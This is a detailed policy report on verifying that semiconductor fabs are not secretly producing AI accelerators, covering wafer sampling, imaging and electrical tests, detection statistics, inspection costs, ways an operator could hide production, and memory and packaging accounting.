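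Inspectors have to look at the saw lanes, which distinguish phone wafers from accelerator wafers much more clearly than the number of exposures does. A lithography machine prints about six phone processors in one exposure, so a phone wafer has about 100 exposures and an accelerator wafer about 60, but the phone wafer also has saw lanes inside each exposure.

Inspectors can learn nothing from a blank wafer, but the grid of dies appears within the first few layers. The transistors are in the lowest layers, so the operator cannot turn phone dies into accelerator dies later. An early photograph therefore remains good evidence as long as inspectors can be sure they are looking at the same wafer.

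Photographing a wafer takes seconds. Inspectors would spend most of their time getting the carrier, checking the wafer's identifier and recording the result. An hour per wafer is a generous allowance. Dust can ruin a wafer, so the camera would have to be inside the fab's clean handling equipment.

This test also reveals the least confidential information. Anyone who buys a phone can open it and measure the processor, so die size is secret only for products not yet on sale. To protect those, the camera could report the spacing of the saw lanes and delete the picture, but inspectors would then have to trust the camera. For problems of this kind, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests neutral verification bodies and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data. It also concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, and suggests reserving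 the most demanding checks for the most critical chips.

Inspectors can't tell what a die does from its size. Some server processors and network switches are also very large, so in a fab that makes them legally, inspectors would need to see the layout to tell them from AI chips.

### Looking through the silicon

Inspectors could put a wafer under a microscope to see a chip's layout, but the top layers of a finished chip obstruct the view. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) explains that the upper metal often forms a regular grid that distributes power and hides the logic below. Inspectors would see more on a half-finished wafer, before the fab adds that grid.

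Huang photographs the chip from behind in infrared light. Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nm, where an ordinary camera sensor still has some sensitivity. Huang removed the infrared filter from a consumer camera, lit the back of a chip with infrared LEDs and used exposures of several seconds. The pictures show blocks of memory, data converters and the circuits that connect the chip to the outside. Each pixel covers about 1.7 micrometres, so individual logic gates are too small to see. Even for processes below 10 nm, Huang expects to measure a memory block to within a few rows or columns.

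Inspectors would not need to see the gates to recognize an accelerator, because its many identical processing blocks should show up as a repeating pattern, unlike the varied parts of a phone processor. At Huang's resolution, imaging an area the size of an accelerator die takes about 13 frames from a 24-megapixel camera, with a total exposure time of a minute or two.

Huang photographed finished chips, which are thinner than uncut wafers. By Huang's figures, 0.3 mm of silicon passes about 10% of the light at 1,000 nm. An uncut wafer is nearly 0.8 mm thick and would pass only about 0.3%, so inspectors would need a longer wavelength and probably a specialised infrared camera.

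Sharper optical images take far longer to capture. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) gives a time of several hours to tens of days to scan a chip-sized area with a conventional high-resolution infrared microscope.

Infrared imaging leaves the wafer intact but reveals the floor plan, meaning which blocks the chip has and how large they are. Competitors can get the same information by buying the product, so the fab's customers would again worry most about unreleased designs.

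### Electrical tests

Inspectors could also use the fab's own probe test, which every die goes through before the saw cuts the wafer. Epoch AI estimates that testing and dicing take roughly one to four weeks for Nvidia's accelerators, which gives inspectors a convenient time to visit.

Each product needs its own arrangement of probes, and probes arranged for a phone processor would not line up with an accelerator's contact pads. An inspector could therefore ask the operator to run the test for the declared product on a sampled wafer and see whether it works. The test leaves only tiny marks, and the fab has to run it anyway.

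The operator controls the tester, however, and could make it display a false result. Kimura, Waite and colleagues (2021) point out in *Applied Failure Analysis Tools and Techniques Toward Integrated Circuit Trust and Assurance* that ordinary tests usually check only a chip's functions and operating limits, not its whole design. A chip could pass every test for the declared product and still contain other circuits. The results would also reveal the yield, which chipmakers keep confidential. For detecting a simple swap, the electrical test adds little to what a photograph shows, and it comes weeks later.

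### Taking a die apart

A laboratory has to destroy the die to see individual transistors. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works on an advanced chip. The laboratory grinds the silicon from the back until less than 5 micrometres remain, removes the rest with a reactive gas, and then strips the wiring layer by layer with a beam of argon ions. A scanning electron microscope photographs each layer, and software joins the pictures. According to the paper, the industry's failure-analysis society lists taking apart a full chip as a significant challenge.

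Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how reliably electron microscopy can find differences between a chip and its design file. One team introduced ten differences between each of four chips and its file, and another team tried to find them by comparing microscope images with the file. The chips were made on older processes, from 90 nm to 28 nm. The second team found 37 of the 40 differences among 3.4 million logic cells. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where one kind of cell had replaced another. The team also flagged 517 cells that matched the file, and blamed dust or debris for 161 false alarms.

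Imaging one or two square millimetres of each chip took 23 to 53 hours, and the analysis took another two to five. At the speed of the 28 nm experiment, one microscope would need about five months to image a whole phone processor and three and a half years for an accelerator die. A 3 nm chip would take longer to image at the same quality because its features are finer.

Imaging at lower resolution is much faster. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives imaging times for a chip 1.5 mm square, with the beam spending 100 microseconds on each pixel. They range from 32 seconds to nearly 31 days, depending on the resolution. An inspector who only wants to identify the type of chip could choose a setting near the fast end, though infrared imaging would give a similar answer without destroying anything.

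X-rays can show fine detail without stripping away the chip's layers. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) describes a Swiss team that achieved 4 nm resolution. The image took 40 hours at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and covered a piece of chip only a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A planned upgrade could in theory cut the time to an hour. Ordinary X-ray machines are much less powerful, but Huang notes that they can measure a die inside a sealed package, which could help inspectors at a packaging plant.

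Electron microscopy is also the test that chip designers would resist most, because a complete set of images would let a competitor reconstruct the circuit. Inspectors should therefore have to show a strong reason for using this test.

### When a test misses an accelerator wafer

Veterinary scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a country that wants to export cattle may have to show that its herds are free of a disease. They test a sample of animals, and no test is perfect. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes a test's performance with two numbers. Sensitivity is the chance that an infected animal tests positive, and specificity is the chance that an uninfected one tests negative.

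For a fab, sensitivity is the chance that inspectors recognise a diverted wafer once they have selected it. To catch a particular wafer they must do both, so a sampling fraction of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 80% give a 0.4% chance. The required sample is therefore the sample for a perfect test divided by the sensitivity. With one wafer from each lot, the 610 samples needed to detect 100,000 accelerators become about 763. For the central goal of 10,000 accelerators a year, the numbers are:

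| Diverted wafers recognised | Wafers needed for a 95% chance of detection | Chance of detection if inspectors examine only 6,128 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,128 | 95% |
| 90% | 6,809 | 93% |
| 80% | 7,660 | 91% |
| 50% | 12,256 | 78% |

A mediocre test therefore weakens inspection surprisingly little. Even if inspectors missed half the accelerator wafers they checked, the operator would still have to get all 585 past them. The limit on diverted wafers after a clean year rises in inverse proportion to the test's sensitivity. At 80% sensitivity, the limit from 600 clean wafers a month is about 620 diverted wafers, or 10,600 accelerators, up from about 500 wafers.

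If checking a wafer is quick and errors are random, inspectors should check more wafers once rather than fewer wafers twice. At 80% sensitivity, checking 1,000 wafers once is equivalent to 800 perfect checks. Checking 500 wafers twice raises the sensitivity to 96% but is equivalent to only 480.

The division works only if the test has an independent chance of recognising each diverted wafer. If the operator has designed its accelerators to look like a permitted chip, the test may fail on every one, and a larger sample will not help.

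### When an honest wafer raises an alarm

Suppose 0.1% of legitimate wafers raise an alarm, perhaps because software misreads a reflection or a worker has put a test wafer in the wrong carrier. If inspectors check 600 wafers a month, an honest fab has a 0.999^600, or 55%, chance of no false alarms that month. It therefore has a 45% chance of at least one in any given month, and should expect about seven a year.

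A single alarm would then be weak evidence of cheating. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives the chance that a randomly chosen sample tests positive:

chance of an alarm = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Here p is the share of diverted wafers, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The first term is the share of wafers that trigger real alarms, and the second is the share that trigger false ones. If the operator hides 10,000 accelerators a year by diverting about 49 of the 100,000 wafers it starts each month, p is 0.049%. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, the first term is 0.039% and the second is 0.1%. Even in this fab, only 28% of alarms would be real.

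Inspectors can solve this with a second test. Meletis and colleagues explain that veterinary scientists usually treat specificity as perfect when a disease is absent or rare, because they investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. Meletis and colleagues warn that this assumption may be unreasonable without a confirmatory test.

In a fab, the second test could be an infrared image of one die. Suppose that, among wafers that raised an alarm, it clears 99% of the legitimate ones and confirms 99% of the diverted ones. Only one legitimate wafer in 100,000 would fail both tests, and the chance of a false accusation over a year would be about 7%. In the fab hiding 10,000 accelerators, 97% of the wafers that failed both tests would be diverted. The extra step would add fewer than 100 wafers to the yearly sample of 7,660. If the operator still disputed the result, a laboratory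 could take a die apart.

This calculation is valid only if the two tests fail for different reasons. A second photograph from the same camera could lead to the same mistake, but an infrared image shows different features, viewed from the other side of the wafer.

The second test can be slow because, on average, only 0.6 wafers a month from an honest fab would need it. Inspectors would have to seal the suspect wafer and the rest of its lot until the result arrives, since the operator might otherwise ship the other 24 wafers or replace the suspect one. Huang raises the related concern that a sample sent to a distant laboratory may pass through many strangers' hands on the way.

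### The cost in wafers and working hours

A fab would lose the most money if inspectors destroyed whole wafers. At Epoch AI's central price of $20,000 per wafer, destroying 600 wafers a month would cost $12 million, or 0.6% of the value of the base-case fab's output. For a goal of 1,000 accelerators a year, inspectors would have to destroy 59,408 wafers worth about $1.2 billion.

Destroying one die from each sampled wafer would be far cheaper. A phone wafer holds about 613 dies, so each costs about $33 to make, and 600 cost about as much as a single wafer. The inspectors could take dies that failed the electrical test, since a faulty die has the same layout as a good one. At a yield of 90%, each phone wafer has about 60 of these. But inspectors can't take a single die until the wafer is sawn into dies, and they would need a reliable record of which wafer each die came from.

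| Test on 600 wafers a month | Total time | Silicon lost |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the whole wafer | 600 hours, including handling | none |
| Infrared image of an area the size of an accelerator die | 20 hours of exposure | none |
| Electron microscopy of 1 mm² | 25,000 hours | 600 dies, about $20,000 |
| Electron microscopy of a whole phone processor | 2.5 million hours | 600 dies, about $20,000 |

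The electron microscopy times are based on the speed that Puschner and colleagues achieved at 28 nm, including analysis. Examining even one square millimetre of every sampled wafer would keep 34 microscopes running day and night. If the laboratory examined only wafers that had already been flagged, the same test would take about 25 hours a month.

At an hour per wafer, photographing 600 wafers a month would take about four full-time inspectors. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assumes that one inspector can verify at least 1,000 AI chips a year, which would mean about seven inspectors for the fab. Even if each inspector cost $500,000 a year, including travel and support, seven would cost $3.5 million, or about 0.015% of the fab's $24 billion yearly output. For a goal of 1,000 accelerators, the fab would need 33 inspectors at an hour per wafer, or 60 at 1,000 chips per inspector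 a year. An automatic camera that photographed every wafer would probably be cheaper.

Delays could cost the fab more than the inspectors do. Six hundred wafers drawn at random come from about 560 lots, or 14% of the 4,000 lots the fab starts in a month. Holding each lot for an hour would hardly matter in a process that takes many weeks, but holding each for several days would disrupt the schedule. Baker assumed that inspectors could verify a fab's production without interrupting it and warned that costs could be much higher if they couldn't. Inspectors could avoid most of the delay by photographing wafers while they wait for their electrical test.

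### Earlier calculations for data centres

The first published estimates of this kind, both from 2023, concerned chips that were already in use. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the owner's declared training runs. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

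s ≥ (Tₘ/T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))

H is the number of operations in the forbidden run, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. The run needs H/(aT) chips, which is a share H/(aTC) of the total number of chips, C. Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period, f is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day, and p is the desired chance of detection.

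The term 1 − e^(−fTₘ) is the chance that a chip saves at least one fingerprint during the period, so it corresponds to the sensitivity of a wafer test.

Shavit applied the formula to a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A training run of about 10^25 operations spread over a year would need about 105 of these chips. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but chipmakers may produce 13 million base-case accelerators in 2026 alone, at the rate implied by Epoch AI's data.

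Baker used a simpler version, which leaves out the chance that a chip has saved no fingerprint:

chips to examine a year = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

M is the number of chips a serious violation would need, N is the total number of chips, and F is the number of times a year inspectors repeat the exercise. Baker's range for a serious violation is 10,000 to 100,000 chips. With a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion chips, inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting a violation at the low end of that range, or 58,000 at the high end. By Baker's rough estimate, the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year when it checks nuclear inventories, and it also verifies 25,000 seals.

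Both formulas also work for wafers. With N at 1.2 million wafers, M at 585 and one round a year, Baker's formula gives about 4,720 wafers for a 90% chance of detection. This is slightly more than the exact answer of 4,713 because the formula allows inspectors to draw the same wafer twice.

Checking one wafer covers many chips, because the fab prints every die on a wafer with the same masks. An inspector can identify all 60 accelerator dies or all 600 phone processors from a single photograph. In a data centre, however, inspecting one chip does not show what the next chip has been running, because the owner can give each chip different work.

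A chip in a data centre can also pass an inspection in March and be used in a forbidden training run in April, so Shavit's inspectors have to keep sampling for as long as the chip is in use. A wafer's product never changes after the first layers, so inspectors only need to identify it once.

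## Which hidden production would a wafer sample miss?

Checking more wafers helps only if inspectors can select the wafers used for hidden chips and notice something wrong with them. An operator could keep wafers off the sampling list, hold back some of the output of an accelerator it is allowed to make, or build accelerators from dies that look like phone processors. Inspectors would then need other checks in the fab and at the plants that add memory and packaging.

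### Wafers that are not on the list

Fabs process many wafers that nobody intends to sell. SEMI's *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast*, from the chip industry's trade association, explains that manufacturers run cheaper test and "dummy" wafers through their lines to tune and monitor the process. Some are new, and others are used wafers that a supplier has cleaned and polished for reuse. Engineers also run experimental wafers, and operators scrap some product wafers partway through processing. If inspectors sample from a list of finished product wafers, they cannot select any of these.

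Records for test wafers may also be poor. Semiconductor Digest advises fabs whose production software doesn't track these wafers adequately to replace the paper sticky notes on their carriers with electronic ones.

An operator would need to hide very few wafers this way. The 585 wafers for 10,000 accelerators are 0.05% of a year's wafer starts, so a fab that really scraps 1% of its wafers would only have to report a scrap rate of 1.05%. If the operator kept 500 of the 585 off the list, the usual sample of 6,128 would have a 35% chance of finding at least one of the other 85, down from 95% with all 585 on the list.

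The remedy is to list every wafer when it enters the fab, whatever its purpose. If the fab started another 120,000 test and engineering wafers a year, sampling them at the same 0.51% would add about 610 examinations. When inspectors select a wafer that the operator has scrapped, they should ask to see the pieces. Baker considers similar cheating at plants that destroy old chips, where an owner might keep chips it claims to have melted. Baker suggests having inspectors or cameras watch the destruction, or storing the chips until they are obsolete.

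Inspectors also need evidence that the list is complete, and counting blank wafers can provide some. The number that suppliers deliver should equal the number shipped, scrapped, in storage and in production. Unlike a plutonium account, this one could in principle balance exactly, because wafers can be counted one by one. But if a wafer spends three months in the fab, about 300,000 are in production at any moment, and inspectors would have to find a discrepancy of 585 or fewer.

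Reclaimed wafers complicate the count because they leave the fab and come back. According to Semiconductor Digest, the supplier that polishes a wafer must re-engrave its identification number in the same place. But if the old number is unreadable, the supplier can engrave one that meets the chipmaker's current requirements. An operator could deliberately damage a number to give a wafer a new identity, so inspectors should examine every wafer that arrives with an unreadable number.

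Lithography records provide a separate check. A wafer that engineers use to measure one film needs only a few steps, while an accelerator wafer goes through the lithography machines for dozens of layers. The 585 diverted wafers fill 24 carriers. If the chip has 50 layers, the operator has to run carriers through the machines with accelerator masks about 1,200 times and falsify the log each time. Genuine engineering wafers can also go through every layer, so inspectors would have to check which masks the machines used. They would also have to be sure they knew about every machine. Baker suggests comparing the building with its declared design to find secret rooms.

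The last chance to catch the wafers inside the fab is at the exit. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent. Its inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle that left a former missile plant and was large enough to carry a relevant missile. Wafers are much easier to smuggle than missiles. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so 585 of them weigh 75 kg and form a 45 cm stack. The usable dies alone would weigh about 31 kg. Guards would therefore have to search cars, parcels and waste bins as well as lorries. Legitimate shipments are easier to check, because 100,000 wafers a month fill about 130 carriers a day.

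### Good dies recorded as faulty

An agreement that permits some accelerators gives the operator a way to cheat without a single false wafer. Suppose 60,000 of the fab's 100,000 monthly wafers legally carry accelerators, which is close to the share expected for TSMC's 3 nm process in 2026. The true usable-die yield is 60%, but the operator reports 58%. The hidden output is

60,000 wafers × 60 dies × 0.02 = 72,000 dies a month

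These make 36,000 pairs a month, or about 34,200 accelerators after packaging losses. Over a year, the operator would gain about 410,000 accelerators, with nearly the computing power of Colossus 2. Producing as many through a swap would require diverting 2,000 wafers a month, and inspectors would almost certainly find at least one of them. But in this case, every wafer they examine contains the product listed in its record.

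The operator could hide 10,000 accelerators a year by understating the yield by just 0.05 percentage points, or one good die in every 34 wafers. Outside estimates of yield are far too imprecise to detect that.

Inspectors could look for the missing dies by picking failed dies at random from the fab's probe-test records and watching the operator retest them. If the operator reports a yield of 58% when the true yield is 60%, nearly 5% of the supposedly faulty dies are good, and a random sample of 62 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the operator hides only enough dies for 10,000 accelerators a year, 0.12% of the rejects are good, and inspectors would need to sample about 2,460 dies a year for the same chance.

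However, one good die among the rejects is much weaker evidence than one diverted wafer. A borderline die may fail one test and pass the next, so inspectors would have to find more good dies among the rejects than chance would explain. The retest also has to happen before the wafer leaves for the packaging plant. Whole wafers travel there with the rejected dies still on them, so someone at the plant could pick out the good "rejects" after the fab's inspectors had finished.

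A violator might not need to falsify the yield. In the simple defect model used earlier, the base-case fab discards about a dozen dies per wafer that have only one defect. Some of these may be too slow or too damaged to sell but good enough for a secret project. If one in ten of these single-defect dies were usable, the violator could make about 35,000 accelerators a month from dies that the records correctly describe as rejects. Inspectors would therefore have to make sure that the operator destroys the fab's rejects, which in this example would number 1.44 million a month and weigh about two tonnes.

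A packaging plant could also hide accelerators by overstating its losses. When packaging fails, the manufacturer discards the dies and the memory attached to them, as Epoch AI notes in its estimates of component use. The fab's 60,000 accelerator wafers supply enough dies for 1.08 million packaging attempts a month. If the plant reported a 6% loss when the true loss was 5%, it could hide 10,800 complete accelerators a month, including their memory.

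Inspectors can make all these diversions harder by requiring an identifier on every die and accounting for each one until the operator installs or destroys it. The industry has its own reasons to want such records. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) describes a proposal by Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD for a secure record of every major step from wafer fabrication to distribution. Digital signatures would link design files and manufacturing data to the finished chip, and independent auditors would review the records. Signatures can reveal that someone later changed a record, but they can't prevent an operator from recording a good die as faulty, so someone still has to examine the die itself.

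Baker warns that an agreement should set a lower limit for each way of cheating than for the total, because the margins of error add up. If inspectors accept unexplained differences of 0.05 percentage points in the scrap rate, 0.05 in the yield and 0.1 in the packaging loss, an operator that used all three in full would gain more than 33,000 accelerators a year. Margins do not add up this way when inspectors sample wafers at random.

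Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic alternative if monitoring turns out to be infeasible, which is to ban the production of new AI chips. A ban would remove the yield problem, because the fab would have no legal accelerator wafers to take a surplus from. Inspectors would still have to check that wafers for other products did not carry accelerators. A ban would also give up the benefits of new chips for permitted uses, which is why Scher and colleagues prefer monitored production.

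### Accelerators made from small dies

A photograph exposes a swap because the accelerator die is so large. A violator with enough engineers could instead design a 100 mm² die, the same size as the phone processor in the wafer's record, and join many of these dies in one package.

The base-case accelerator contains 1,628 mm² of silicon. Matching it would take about 17 small dies, or perhaps 20 if each needs extra circuitry to communicate with the others. A wafer yields about 550 working dies of this size. At 20 dies each, that is enough for 26 accelerators after a 5% packaging loss, compared with 17 in the base case. The operator would need only 383 wafers for 10,000 accelerators. Packaging 20 dies together is more likely to fail, but even with a 30% loss the operator would need 520 wafers.

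The smaller number of wafers raises the sample for a 95% chance of detection from 6,128 to about 9,350 a year. That assumes inspectors recognise every small-die accelerator wafer they examine. If they do not, the sample grows quickly:

| Small-die wafers recognised | Wafers to examine a year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9,350 |
| 80% | 11,700 |
| 50% | 18,700 |
| 10% | 93,500 |
| 0% | no sample is large enough |

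The bottom row applies to inspectors who rely on photographs of the whole wafer. Infrared images should work much better. Inspectors could buy the phone, photograph its processor and check whether the dies on the wafer have the same layout, without having to work out what the die does. Imaging 780 wafers a month at two frames per die would take less than four hours of exposure.

The fab's own probe test would also catch a simple imitation. A careful designer could copy the layout of the phone processor's contacts, but the die would still have to produce the correct outputs during the test, unless the operator falsified them. Electron microscopy could settle most disputes about a suspicious die.

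All these comparisons fail if the operator invents a product. It could register the small accelerator die as a networking chip for a little-known customer and give inspectors a matching sample. Every wafer would then match its record. Inspectors would have to judge the chip's function from its layout, perhaps by looking for large arrays of matrix-multiplication circuits or a wide connection to memory. They could also ask where the chips went. Making 10,000 accelerators would take about 210,000 small dies, and a genuine networking chip sold in that quantity should appear in equipment that inspectors can find and open.

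False customer information has already helped one company obtain AI chips on a large scale. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Chinese technology company Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend accelerators from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. It reports that Huawei has used shell companies to place orders. At the base case's 36 usable dies per wafer, that many dies would take about 80,000 wafers. If inspectors had only compared those wafers with the customer's order, they would have found nothing wrong, however many they checked.

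### Counting memory and packaging

After the fab, an accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and few other products use much of either. In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only 10 to 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI. A separate Epoch AI estimate puts the memory and packaging shares both above 90%. A hidden accelerator therefore takes up a much larger share of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging than of its advanced logic wafers.

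Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, or about eight each. At that rate, and with a 5% packaging loss, 10,000 base-case accelerators would need about 84,000 stacks. If each accelerator has 288 gigabytes, like Nvidia's B300, those stacks would cost $36 million to $45 million at Epoch AI's figure of $12 to $15 a gigabyte for an older type of memory.

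CoWoS also uses 300 mm wafers, which carry the connections between the dies and the memory. Epoch AI uses the areas of the parts to estimate how many packages fit on a wafer. Two 814 mm² dies and eight memory stacks of 11 by 11 mm cover about 2,600 mm². The formula for dies on a round wafer gives 13 packages per wafer, so 10,000 accelerators would take about 810 packaging wafers. Gaps between the parts could raise the number of wafers to nearly 1,000.

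| Input | Needed for 10,000 accelerators | World supply in 2025 | Share of supply | Accelerators possible from the supply not used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 585 | 3.2–3.5 million | 0.02% | about 50 million |
| Packaging wafers | 810 | about 640,000 | 0.13% | about 1 million |
| High-bandwidth memory | 84,000 stacks | $35 billion | 0.10–0.13% | 0.8–1 million |

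The last column shows roughly how much production could be hidden without contradicting the market figures. Based on logic wafers alone, about 50 million accelerators could be hidden, because most logic wafers go into phones, computers and other products. Including memory and packaging reduces that to about 1 million, which is still 100 times the goal of 10,000 a year.

The remaining supply is also hard to interpret because, according to Epoch AI, it can include other companies' chips, stockpiles, unused capacity and errors in the estimates. A very large quantity can still show up in it. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of memory that Epoch AI could not assign to the four designers rose to between 36% and 38%, as Chinese companies stockpiled memory before US export controls took effect. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in the month after the controls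 were announced and before they were enforced. That is more than 80 times what 10,000 accelerators need.

Inspectors with access to the factories could do better than market estimates by giving every memory stack a serial number and requiring each packaging plant to account for the stacks it receives. A violator would then have to explain what happened to 84,000 of them. The tight market would also help. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 97% of the supply in the last quarter of 2025, so a new buyer would have been competing with companies that wanted every stack they could get.

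### Where the later checks fail

A packaging plant can hide high-bandwidth memory by attaching it to non-functional chips, so that the memory is recorded as used. Patel and colleagues describe how CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied such chips, which allowed the memory to reach China after the controls began. They believe the practice stopped after they exposed it. An operator that falsely reports failed packages would also have memory that is recorded as used. Inspectors would therefore need to check that packaged chips work and watch the destruction of those that do not.

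A violator could also package its dies on an undeclared line. Producing 10,000 accelerators a year takes only about 68 packaging wafers a month, roughly a thousandth of the 65,000 to 75,000 a month that TSMC could process at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten consider production easy to monitor partly because no alternative matches TSMC's packaging in scale and yield, but a line this small would not need TSMC's scale.

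Such a line would probably waste many dies, so the operator would have to divert more wafers, and the sample would be more likely to find one. If half the packages failed, each wafer would yield nine accelerators instead of 17, and the operator would have to divert 1,111 wafers. The usual sample of 6,128 would then have a 99.7% chance of finding at least one of them. The operator would also need about 160,000 memory stacks.

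A country with its own memory industry might supply the high-bandwidth memory stacks itself. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. Diverting 84,000 of them would take about 4% of its output. Epoch AI still describes high-bandwidth memory as the key bottleneck in Huawei's production and does not expect Chinese supply to let Huawei catch up with Nvidia by 2030. But a secret project with 10,000 accelerators can still get enough memory even when a shortage limits the national industry to a few hundred thousand.

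A violator could also use the slower memory found in graphics cards and phones, which would not appear in the accounts of high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues consider these types unsuitable for the leading language models, both for large-scale use and for modern reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A violator that accepted the slower speed would need more accelerators for the same work, and therefore more wafers.

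Inspectors cannot use memory or packaging accounts to detect dies that the violator stores. Huawei stored TSMC dies on a large scale, and this stock, which Patel and colleagues call its "die bank", sustained its accelerator production through 2024 and 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the research firm TechInsights later took apart several Ascend 910C accelerators and found TSMC dies alongside an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. An operator under an agreement could likewise divert 585 wafers, store the dies and wait to buy memory until the agreement collapsed or the operator was ready to leave it. Until then, inspectors could find the violation only by catching the wafers in the fab or at its exits, or by finding the stored dies.

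## How do the estimates change for other fabs and chips?

Hidden accelerators are easier to find when the fab is small, yields are low, or the chips are weak. All three apply to a Chinese fab making Huawei's Ascend accelerators, where inspectors would need only about a tenth of the base-case sample to detect the same amount of hidden computing power. But if accelerators double in performance without using more silicon, inspectors have to examine twice as many wafers.

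### One formula for any fab

If each diverted wafer yields c accelerators, a violator that wants G accelerators has to divert G/c wafers. Putting that number into the earlier shortcut for sample sizes gives

n ≈ ln(1/β) × N × c / G

As before, n is the yearly sample, N is the fab's yearly wafer starts, and β is the accepted chance of a miss. The formula's results are at most 4% above the exact values for all four quantities in the main sample-size table.

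The sample grows in proportion to both the fab's output and c. Higher yields, smaller dies and fewer dies per accelerator all raise c. A violator can then reach the goal quantity by diverting fewer wafers, so inspectors must examine more. A larger goal quantity makes the sample smaller.

Suppose inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting 100,000 hidden accelerators a year, and that each wafer yields 17.1 accelerators, as in the base case. They would need to examine about 150 wafers a year in a single fab phase with 25,000 wafer starts a month, compared with about 610 in the base case. They would need to examine about 1,100 at a site with 180,000 wafer starts a month, the level that TSMC's suppliers expected the company's total 3 nm production to reach in late 2026.

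The sampling fraction is about 0.05% in all three cases. But the 5,848 diverted wafers would be nearly 2% of the small fab's yearly output and less than 0.3% of the large site's, so customers of the small fab are more likely to notice missing chips.

### Which inputs matter most?

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their base-case values, with a goal of 10,000 accelerators a year and a 95% chance of detection.

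| Input | Range | Wafers to examine a year | Largest sample divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal quantity | 1 million down to 1,000 accelerators | 60 to 59,400 | 990 |
| Wafer starts a month | 25,000 to 180,000 | 1,500 to 11,000 | 7.2 |
| Dies per accelerator | two down to one | 6,100 to 12,200 | 2.0 |
| Detection probability | 90% to 99% | 4,700 to 9,400 | 2.0 |
| Usable-die yield | 50% to 85% | 5,100 to 8,700 | 1.7 |

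The goal quantity affects the sample size far more than anything about the fab or the chip. Even if wafer starts, dies per accelerator and yield all moved to the ends of their ranges together, the sample would only go from about 1,300 wafers to 31,000, a factor of 24. It therefore makes sense for negotiators to settle the goal quantity before they argue over yield.

Yield is at the bottom of the table, but inspectors are less able to check it than any other input. They can count wafer starts and open a package to count its dies. If they don't trust the yield the operator reports, they can assume 85%, which raises the base-case sample by about 40%.

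The number of dies per accelerator no longer matters if the agreement sets its goal in H100-equivalents. An accelerator with one die instead of two has about half the computing power, so the violator needs about twice as many accelerators and diverts about the same number of wafers.

### A Chinese fab making Ascend accelerators

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's leading maker of advanced chips. Export controls prevent it from buying the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses, so it prints its finest layers in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and causes more defects.

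Estimates of how many wafers SMIC can make this way vary widely. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gave 20,000 wafers a month on the 7 nm process in early 2025. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites the think tank's sources as saying that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 by the end of that year. Patel and colleagues expected 45,000 by then and 60,000 in 2026, and called this forecast conservative. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, put China's total output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, in February 2026.

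Idle machines probably don't explain the gap. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), although that figure covers the whole company, not just its 7 nm lines.

Wasil and colleagues suggested bounding a fab's output by its number of lithography machines, but that doesn't help much here either, because the bound is too loose. AEI, an American think tank, estimated in April 2026 that the 90 or so suitable machines Chinese firms bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafers. Its inputs suggest about two million a year, if each machine makes 2.4 million passes a year and a wafer needs roughly 100. That is about 170,000 wafers a month, roughly three times the highest of the other estimates for 2026. This figure assumes that the machines never stop and make nothing else.

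The example below uses 40,000 wafer starts a month, halfway between 20,000 and 60,000.

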